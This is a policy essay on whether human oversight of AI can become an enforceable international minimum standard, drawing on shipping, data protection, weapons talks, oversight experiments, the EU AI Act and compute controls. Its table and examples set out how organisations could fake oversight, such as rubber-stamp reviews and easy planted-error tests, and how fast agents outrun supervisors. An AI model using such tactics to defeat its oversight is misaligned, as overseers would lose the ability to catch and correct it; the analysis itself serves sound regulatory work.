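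The code has applied since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. Its first years are meant for gathering experience, and the IMO's safety committee is due to set up a working group on this in December 2026. Work on a binding version continues in 2028. The IMO expects to adopt this version as a new chapter of SOLAS by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026)).

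Until then, a flag state may follow the code or make its own arrangements with a ship's owner, as it could before the code existed. Once the code is part of SOLAS, port inspectors can apply it to foreign ships, though some of what they need to see will be in a control centre in another country. The United States also supports the plan, whereas it did not support the carbon price. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes the United States as a leader in the IMO's work on autonomous ships since 2018.

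A major advantage of this order of events is that the IMO will have several years of voyages to learn from before it decides what a master on shore must be able to do, whereas the driver rule was binding long before anyone could test an alternative. The drawback is that flag states can compete for autonomous ships in the meantime, and owners who have invested under loose national rules will have a reason to oppose strict ones in 2030.

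### A right to have one's views considered

Data protection is the closest of these fields to the decisions that Larkfield and the welfare office make. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 originally had no specific rule on automated decisions, but states strengthened the human safeguard as machines improved. The modernised version of 2018 added a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects a person and is based solely on automated processing, "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

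The right requires someone to consider the person's views, but it does not say that a human must make the decision. The EU's GDPR is more explicit, since it gives people the right to obtain human intervention in many such cases. The modernised convention also lets a state authorise fully automated decisions by law, provided the law contains suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" leaves another gap. Suppose Larkfield's software refuses a claim and an employee approves the refusal after four seconds. Larkfield could argue that the decision was not solely automated, so the claimant has no right to a hearing under this article. A court might disagree. In 2023, the EU's highest court interpreted similar words in the GDPR broadly, holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But that ruling does not bind countries outside the EU.

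The modernised treaty needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Moldova's, on 15 May 2026, was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). By then the treaty had been open for signature for more than seven years. The 1981 version still binds states, but it lacks the right. If the new version takes effect, national data protection authorities will enforce it, and a committee of the parties will be able to evaluate how well each country's measures work. That would be closer to Basel's peer review than anything the AI Convention requires.

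### What financial regulators suggest

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mainly from the G20 economies. On 10 June 2026 it published a consultation report with 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), human oversight is part of managing an AI system over its lifetime, alongside risk assessment, model selection, data governance, explainability and performance monitoring. The board of directors' oversight of the firm's AI strategy is covered separately.

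These practices are voluntary. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes them as ones that firms "can consider adopting". The FSB seems aware that they may soon become outdated, because it asked whether they were flexible enough for newer types of AI. Comments were due by 22 July 2026 (FSB (2026)).

The Basel capital rules weren't binding on states either, but they spread, and they gave regulators a number to write into law. The list of good practices has "human oversight" as a heading, which gives regulators nothing comparable. A regulator could use the list as a starting point for stricter national rules, and a bank that ignored it entirely might have to justify that decision after a costly failure.

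### Autonomous weapons

States have argued longest about human control of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The general laws of war apply to these weapons, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported that binding standards written specifically for them were "virtually non-existent" in March 2026.

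A group of government experts agreed on a text on 4 September 2026. Earlier drafts had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the final text deliberately changes the order to "control and human judgment". In the new phrase, "human" describes only the judgment, so a limit in the weapon's software could count as control. In the debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel said that the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human control is only one of several kinds that may be needed. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the change.

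The wording reflected a disagreement about whether a person must be able to step in after a weapon has started operating. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, replied that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not necessarily mean controlling the weapon directly. On that view, a commander who sets an air defence system to fire only at missiles, within a certain area and for one hour, may be exercising control without approving any single shot.

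In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but not when it carries schoolchildren that afternoon. These two rules would be easier to state precisely than "judgment", and might be easier to check in a weapon's design.

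All the main military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, supported the final text, but several governments accepted it on terms that left it little force, making it close to what Drezner calls a sham standard. Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control (United Nations). Russia maintained that states should decide the forms of control for themselves. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

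In November 2026 the convention's parties had to decide what to do with the text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

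The supporters could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty of their own, as other states did with landmines in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out some of the states best able to build them.

### The US-China statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment without legal force. It doesn't define human control, and it gives neither government a way to check whether the other complies.

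The agreement shows that the two leading AI powers can agree on a principle of human control even while they compete. But this case was unusually easy, because a government that let a computer launch its missiles could be destroyed because of a software error. Each side therefore has a strong reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. By contrast, a state that loosens oversight of claims software gains business and leaves much of the risk to the claimants.

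The promise also covers only the decision to use the weapons. It doesn't prevent AI from analysing the radar data or ranking the options for a response. The promise would still be kept if a president had ten minutes to decide and gave the order based only on a machine's warning of incoming missiles.

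## Can human oversight be defined and inspected precisely enough?

An inspector could easily check whether an organisation has a named overseer, a stop control and complete logs. It is much harder to check whether the overseer catches mistakes, which is usually the reason for having one. In experiments, trained people often accepted wrong AI outputs, though they also corrected some. The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many of them the overseer finds, but the score depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses.

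### Seven things an inspector could check

| Candidate | Kind of rule | What an inspector would look at | How an organisation could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named overseer who may override | Equipment | Job description and access rights | Appoint someone whose bonus depends on speed |
| Working stop control | Equipment | Whether pressing it halts the system | Make it clear that nobody should press it |
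| Logs | Equipment | Records of outputs and human decisions | Record every click as a review |
| Staffing ratio | Equipment | Payroll and caseload | Count staff who mostly do other work |
| Minimum review time | Equipment | How long each file was open | Leave files open on a second screen |
| Override rate | Performance | Share of outputs that reviewers changed | Set a quota of trivial changes |
| Detection of planted errors | Performance | Share of deliberate mistakes that reviewers caught | Plant easy mistakes, or warn reviewers first |

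Review time counts as equipment here because, like staffing, it is an input rather than a result. Logs matter most for inspection because an inspector needs them to work out caseloads, review times and overrides. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that systems record both the software's proposed decision and the person's final one.

The override rate is the hardest measure to interpret. If reviewers change 1% of decisions, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may be approving decisions without reading them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool 70% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether they were right to depart from it in the other 30%.

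### Forty-eight seconds per case

Suppose country A requires a person to review every decision, and the claims firm Larkfield gives each reviewer 600 cases in an eight-hour day. That leaves 48 seconds per case if the reviewer takes no breaks. A check took six minutes in the earlier example, so a reviewer could do only 80 a day. Larkfield still complies, because a person opens and approves every file.

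At this pace, Larkfield's million claims take about 13,300 hours to review instead of 100,000. Larkfield needs about eight reviewers instead of 63, and pays about €333,000 a year instead of €2.5 million. Country A could keep its strict rule but let firms comply for little more than the €250,000 they would pay in country B, just by never asking about caseloads.

A minimum average review time wouldn't solve this. A reviewer could spend six minutes on each of 70 files and just under seven seconds on each of the other 530, and the average would still be 48 seconds. That might be better than spending 48 seconds on every file, provided the reviewer picked the 70 riskiest. But if the software picks them, any mistakes it hasn't flagged will get less than seven seconds of review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach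 the reviewers, not only on how competent the reviewers are.

Research on time pressure gives some reason to regulate the pace of work, but it doesn't establish a specific limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support. In 38 of them, about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not change that share, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

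### Do overseers catch mistakes?

The best-known sceptic, Ben Green, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. London police officers, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges often depart from an algorithm's advice, but they typically make worse decisions when they do. Green argues that requiring oversight therefore gives governments false confidence in bad software and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame onto junior staff. He notes an exception in Allegheny County,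 Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group worked alone. A second had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of system they had.

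Participants were no less likely to follow the biased system than the fair one. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those with the biased system discriminated against them. Yet even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An inspector who relied on override rates would have rated this oversight highly, even though it did not prevent discrimination.

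The experiment discouraged participants from resisting the biased advice, because they earned more when their chosen applicants did well, and most would have maximized their pay by always following the AI. But employers and banks also reward results, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

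Expertise only partly protects overseers from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A rule that overseers must be qualified would have prevented the worst results, but more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions would still have been rated incorrectly.

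More recent studies use AI that writes text and code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to supervise a coding agent. Some of its code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects, and in 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, so measuring keystrokes might have missed the time they spent thinking.

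*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a study of 46 doctors. The doctors answered questions about skin disease, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. But this depended on how convincing the AI's evidence looked. Doctors kept the right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the wrong one, compared with 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support it.

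The rise in accuracy shows that AI helped the doctors, but not that the doctors made the AI safer. To test that, researchers have to compare doctors using AI with the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that made this comparison. Doctors with AI made better diagnoses than doctors without it, but showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

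The most favourable result comes from research. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts scored 280 runs of AI-assisted social science without knowing how each was set up, and the paper concludes that human oversight makes such work reliable. A run counted as a success if the person in charge spotted a flaw and refused to publish. This scoring makes sense for research, where an unpublished paper harms few people, but a welfare office can't assume that every refusal is safe.

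*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies a weakness common to all this evidence. Most experiments use artificial tasks and indirect measures, and researchers know little about how people oversee AI in their actual jobs. The experiments do show that appointing a competent person guarantees very little, but they don't show that oversight always fails. The differences between them suggest that much depends on the task and on how the software presents its answer.

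### How far could regulators trust planted errors?

AESIA's guide suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately makes mistakes to see whether its overseers notice. In one example, the software proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to spot and correct the error. Of the candidate measures for regulators, this is the closest to a capital ratio, because an organisation can't score well merely by employing people.

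A detection rate of 80% may not mean the same thing in two countries, as a capital ratio of 8% roughly does, because it depends on how hard the errors are to find. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A government that wanted its firms to look good could test them with easy errors, much as banks favoured assets with low risk weights. States could agree on a common set of test cases, but they would have to keep it secret and adapt it to each country's language and law, since a refusal of benefits that is wrong in Norway might be correct in Japan.

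Small tests are also unreliable. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors has about a one in six chance of catching at least eight out of ten planted ones. With 50 planted errors, the chance of catching at least 80% falls well below one in a hundred. But at six minutes a case, reviewing those 50 takes five hours, not counting any correct cases mixed in to hide them.

Reviewers may also do better in the test than at work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research finding that tests with planted defects can overstate how many real ones people detect. One likely reason is that people are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and a test has to contain more errors than a normal day. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because they could harm someone in live use. Reviewers may well know, then, that they are being tested. Alertness also seems to fade quickly.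 Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and some public services. Providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its limits, interpret and override its outputs, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August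 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

The article mostly describes what overseers must be able to do, and sets no caseload, review time or detection rate. It is most precise about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. An organisation may not act on a match from one of these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

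The article also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is the right target and suggest that the law might regulate the risk of bias directly. They also object that the Act concentrates on providers, even though the bias partly depends on overseers' working conditions. For example, no software vendor chose Larkfield's caseload of 600.

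In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer is adequately trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure how many bad outputs they catch. The checklist is cheap, but an auditor using it may pass oversight that doesn't work. The experiment is expensive, and its result may not carry over to another workplace. They suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

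### What the draft standards add

European standards bodies are writing a standard to turn Article 14 into detailed requirements. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an English version of the draft published by the German standards institute DIN, lists sections on how quickly a person must react, what to do when nobody could intervene in time, and overseers who have too much to do. It has separate sections on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, so the draft goes beyond the wording of the Act. It also distinguishes between the powers to disregard an output, override it, reverse it, and bring the system to a safe state.

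The draft appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October, according to DIN. A companion draft on logs, part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May. Another draft on logs, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), would be both a European and an international standard and is planned for publication in June 2027.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have also drafted guidance on oversight itself, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It covers organisations of every type, and the comment period closed in February 2026. Because it is guidance, it can give states a shared vocabulary but not a minimum standard, unless they make parts of it compulsory.

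### Can a rule cover fast or numerous agents?

Suppose Larkfield replaces its claims software with 100 AI agents, each of which takes an action every ten seconds. Together they take 36,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spent 48 seconds on each would need 480 hours, or 60 working days, to check one hour of actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of oversight assume software that produces an output and passes it to a person. That assumption fails when the agents act on their own outputs.

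A person who only watches may also have too little time to react. The Parliament Magazine describes a 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator was in the seat and had the controls, so the car might have passed a checklist for human oversight.

A rule could instead limit how much harm agents can do before a person stops them. If Larkfield's agents pay two claims a second, averaging €400 each, and a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a fault and halt them, they will pay out €240,000 first. A state could cap such losses at, say, €50,000. Larkfield could comply by slowing the agents down or by holding each payment for five minutes before the money leaves. An inspector could test either measure by triggering a fault and timing the response. The same approach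 would work for other actions that people can delay or undo, such as sending letters or changing records.

This kind of limit only helps if somebody notices the fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says the effectiveness of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them and whether intervening works. A limit on payments deals only with the last of these, so it does nothing about agents that underpay every claimant by 3%, which may look normal on a supervisor's screen. States could therefore more easily specify how quickly people must be able to stop agents, and what agents may not do without approval, than how well people must understand what the agents are doing.

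### Would proxies be good enough?

The case for relying on equipment rests on shipping, where tanker owners installed the required ballast tanks but ignored discharge limits. Requiring overseers, logs and stop controls would at least let inspectors catch organisations that have none. It would also make other checks possible, because nobody can investigate a caseload of 600 without records. A government could adopt such a rule now, while researchers are still working out how to measure oversight.

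The objection is that ballast tanks worked without extra effort from the crew, whereas a reviewer with a long queue finds it easiest to approve. If certificates then reassure the public, an empty procedure may be worse than none, which is essentially Green's complaint. Green would require public agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm. Walter (2023) similarly argues for relying on human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

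The objection is convincing for rules that leave the reviewer free to click "approve", but software can remove that option. Larkfield's system could refuse to send a rejection letter until two people had each read the claim and recorded a decision, without seeing the software's answer or each other's. Neither could simply agree with the software or the other reviewer, and if they were guessing, their answers would often differ. This would be much closer to a ballast tank. The draft European standard has sections on blocking unreviewed matches and keeping reviewers independent, though only for remote identification. But at six minutes a check, reviewing each of Larkfield's 200,000 refusals twice would cost €1 million a year, double the cost of a single review.

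Even then, an inspection would go out of date faster than a ship's, because a ship's tanks stay in place. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose standard labels for comparing AI systems across borders, and point out that a model may meet situations that its certification did not cover. Their labels would report bias, energy use and the origin of the training data, but not human oversight. A regulator who tested Larkfield's reviewers in January would have to test them again after a software update in March, because the new version might make mistakes they had not learned to look for.

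## How could a minimum standard for AI oversight be enforced?

A state can require human oversight of any AI service that its employers and public offices use, wherever the supplier is. That protects its own residents but gives other states little reason to change their rules. Researchers have proposed stronger penalties, such as trade bans on whole countries and the loss of access to AI chips. Governments would take these penalties seriously, but they are too broad for individual failures of oversight, such as a reviewer not reading the file.

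### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. States would first agree on minimum standards and write them into their own laws. The organisation would then check whether each state's law meets the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could refuse to sell AI chips to that state.

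Certifying states keeps companies' secrets within their own countries because, under the proposal, each AI developer deals only with its own country's regulator. If international inspectors examined the leading developers directly, rival states might learn how those developers train their models. A state without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still have to punish breaches itself.

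Aviation is the closest model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground an aircraft, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short. The International Maritime Organization also audits states, and ports can act on its findings. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, reviews countries' laws and also checks whether countries achieve 11 practical outcomes. All three bodies assess countries but leave penalties to states.

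As evidence that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved in those 75 years, so audits can explain only part of the fall. Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with the money-laundering recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but concede that it is hard to tell whether criminals launder less money. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) write that certification commonly fails because the holder doesn't practise what the certificate stands for or because the programme doesn't achieve its goals. The money-laundering figures can't rule out the second failure, because countries could comply with the recommendations without reducing laundering.

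Human oversight is especially vulnerable to being required by law but not enforced. Country B could pass a law requiring a person to review every refused claim, collect its certificate and never send an inspector to Larkfield. To catch this, the organisation would have to test reviewers in dozens of countries, and it would face all the problems of using planted errors.

The proposal would also have a large gap because it leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers. Any rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they exist. A government could therefore escape a standard by moving a programme to its security ministry.

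### Making the trade ban compulsory

Trager and colleagues suggest making a ban on trade with uncertified states a condition of certification. Normally each member would rather let others bear the cost of punishing an outsider. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the ban only by acting together.

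The same rule makes the departure of a large member more dangerous. In the simple game with many small states, a strict state scores 1 + 2*s*, where *s* is the members' share of the market, and a loose one scores 2. If members hold 60% of the market, strict states score 2.2 and have reason to stay. If states with 15% of the market then leave, the members' share falls to 45% and strict states score 1.9, so the rest gain by leaving too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could start such a cascade.

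*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, who also co-wrote the proposal, suggests starting with only a few major players. That is realistic only if the founders' markets are large enough to pass the tipping point.

### Borrowing Basel's buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adapts six Basel III mechanisms, including risk-based capital buffers, to the AI systems that developers use in-house. Instead of holding capital, a developer would have safety measures in place, such as independent tests or limits on who may use a system. The riskier the system, the more measures it would need.

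To score a system's potential for harm, a regulator would multiply the computation used to train it by two numbers between 0 and 1. One is for its autonomy and the other for its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. In the paper's example, a company used 300 trillion trillion calculations to train a research agent. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give a score of 31.5. But because the company has disclosed too little to confirm these estimates, the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to about 64, above the illustrative threshold of 50 for the strictest tier.

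The scheme therefore penalizes secrecy, which is a strength. It also gives less weight to tests by people who aren't independent or who have limited access to the system. The company's agent has had 1,680 hours of testing, but only 588 count because the company's own staff did most of the work. The strictest tier requires 1,000 hours, so the company cannot give the agent more users or tools until independent evaluators have tested it further.

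The score has a serious flaw as a minimum standard, though, because it measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as that one, the agent's cautious autonomy figure halves to 0.425, its score falls to about 32, and the agent leaves the strictest tier even though it has not changed. A minimum should not loosen for existing systems just because new ones are more dangerous, although the paper presents it as an advantage that the scale moves with the industry.

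None of the measures shows whether a person can notice an error and stop the agent, so a regulator would have to add a test, such as planting errors. To limit gaming of the scores, the paper proposes outside audits and standard tables for assigning autonomy and reach. The tables would work like Basel III's output floor.

The second mechanism worth testing is the capital buffer that bank regulators raise during a lending boom. The AI version would be based on an index of how fast the leading developers' systems are becoming more capable and widespread. If the index rose sharply, the regulator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten the requirements. The paper argues that rules which relax in quieter periods are more likely to survive changes of government.

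In banking, the regulator releases the buffer when a boom ends. AI capabilities may keep rising quickly for years, in which case the requirements would not relax. A government may also be least willing to use its discretion during a surge, when it most fears that its companies will fall behind. Basel III partly deals with this by having other members apply a country's boom buffer to their own banks' loans in that country. An AI version would need a similar rule, or developers could move their most closely regulated work abroad.

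National regulators would check compliance. To put international pressure on countries, the paper proposes a public dashboard of their progress, mutual recognition, and a link to export controls. Without that link, a country that stayed out would lose little but its reputation. Formal peer review would let outsiders judge each country's compliance, but a bad grade in such a review did not make the EU change its exemption for derivatives. The paper also acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet to audit, and that the ratios and tiers it proposes could give false assurance.

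### Conditions on imported AI services

The shipping conventions' rule of "no more favourable treatment" would be simpler to copy. A country would require human oversight of every AI service used on its residents, including services from states that had rejected the minimum standard. The EU's AI Act already works much like this, since it keeps non-compliant systems off the EU market. The importing state checks compliance, and a supplier that fails loses its customers there.

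A country can enforce a standard on a foreign cloud service through the local businesses that use it, even though the service never passes through a port. If an insurer in country A uses Larkfield's software, A's regulator can fine the insurer for refusing claims without proper review. The insurer will then demand logs and the right to test Larkfield's reviewers before it signs a contract. This works much less well when residents buy a service directly. If someone in country A asks a foreign chatbot for medical advice, there is no local business to inspect.

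A standard is harder to enforce on goods, because a customs officer can't tell from a chair whether AI in an uncertified country designed it. Trager and colleagues describe how timber certifiers address a similar problem by tracking wood through each company that handles it. They note that digital files can be just as hard to tell apart, although methods exist for marking where they came from. Tracing AI through every supply chain would be expensive, and it makes little sense as a way to enforce human oversight unless the AI made decisions about people.

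Country A can't enforce a standard for open-weight models by shutting out a foreign supplier, because anyone can download and run them. An employer in A could run one on its own computers and remove any stop control the developer had included. But the employer is under A's jurisdiction, so A can require it to restore the control and have someone review rejections. Open weights are therefore a smaller problem for overseeing decisions than for overseeing the developer, who may be abroad and have no further control over the model.

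The largest gap in enforcement is a developer's own use of AI. If Larkfield's supplier lets an agent rewrite its internal software, no service crosses a border. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* observes that developers often use their most capable systems in-house before releasing them, while product rules apply mainly on release. Country A could refuse to buy anything from a developer that doesn't oversee its internal agents, but it would then be judging work done in another country, which its inspectors may never see.

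### Would world trade rules allow it?

The World Trade Organization lets members restrict trade where necessary to protect life, health or essential security interests. Trager and colleagues argue that controls based on agreed standards would probably qualify if they reduced the risks from AI. They are defending their own proposal, and they accept that it is debatable whether these trade rules cover AI at all.

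Their argument also fits some kinds of AI better than others. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon plainly threatens life. For software that unfairly rejects job applicants, a government would have to rely on a ground other than protecting life, such as the privacy or public morals exceptions in the WTO's agreement on services.

Under most of these exceptions, a WTO panel would ask how important the aim was, how much the measure contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. A ban on all AI from country B could fail on the last question, because it would shut out a careful company along with Larkfield. Country B could argue that A should inspect each service instead. A's best reply would be that such inspections don't work, because its inspectors can't watch reviewers in another country. The case for judging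 the state instead of each service is stronger when oversight is harder to check from abroad.

A condition that applied equally to domestic and foreign services would be easier to defend because it would not single out any country. Basing it on an agreed international standard would also help its defence. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on such standards, but it covers goods, and Larkfield sells a service.

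### Could one state supply the oversight another omits?

Under the global minimum tax, Germany can collect the tax that the island doesn't charge. Suppose Larkfield refuses the claims of 40,000 people in country A each year, and country B requires no review. Country A could have its own officials check those refusals and bill Larkfield. At six minutes each, the checks would take 4,000 hours and cost €100,000, or €2.50 a refusal. Larkfield would save nothing on these claims by being in country B. Country B might then require the reviews itself to keep the reviewers' jobs there.

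The analogy holds so far only because the claimants live in country A. Country A could also charge for the 160,000 refusals that affect people elsewhere. That would raise €400,000 and remove the rest of Larkfield's advantage, but nobody would have reviewed those claims. A minimum tax is met once a tax authority collects the missing money, but charging for missing oversight only removes the profit from omitting it.

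A charge above €2.50 would make hiring reviewers cheaper for Larkfield than paying it. But Larkfield could spend even less by giving each refusal 48 seconds, which costs about 33 cents, and saying that a person had reviewed it. No accepted unit measures how much oversight a hurried review lacks, whereas a tax shortfall is measured in percentage points. A state can also collect tax two years late with interest, but a family facing eviction needs the review before it loses its home.

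The parent company's home state could enforce the standard more effectively. If Larkfield belonged to a German group, Germany could require the group to follow German oversight rules in every country, much as the income inclusion rule covers a group's foreign profits. People abroad would then get actual reviews. But the group could escape the requirement by moving its headquarters, and a backstop that only collected money would not replace the reviews.

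The monitoring service in Trager and colleagues' proposal comes closest to overseeing companies across borders, but it normally works by invitation. They also consider letting a leading state monitor foreign companies as a condition of trade, but warn that this would be controversial and might make the international certificate less valuable. Given how Congress responded to the backstop in the minimum tax, a charge on foreign AI companies could easily provoke retaliation.

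### Chips and cloud computing

Developers need vast numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable models. Ho and colleagues note that a few countries host the chip supply chain and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Those countries could restrict sales to states that accept the minimum standard. Chip makers and cloud companies would do much of the checking, and states that rejected the standard would lose the means to build frontier models.

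Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that depends on this kind of control. A company could continue training a model beyond a set amount of computation only under the supervision of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would test the model during development, and accredited auditors would examine the company's security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the company pause. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty must include the United States and China, and ideally it would also cover military models.

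To find unreported projects, governments would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses. They could also follow chip sales through customs records, look for data centres by satellite and inspect sites. Tracking devices inside the chips might help, but they need more research.

This is a form of human oversight, since officials could stop a project before anyone used the model. But they would need to know when to stop it. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that current tests can't certify a system as safe. Officials will need stronger evidence to pause a project worth billions than to ask for another test.

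The threshold is also hard to set. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from a billion trillion calculations to ten trillion trillion, a ten-thousandfold difference. And any fixed threshold weakens as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues reported in 2023 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, which many more companies and governments could afford.

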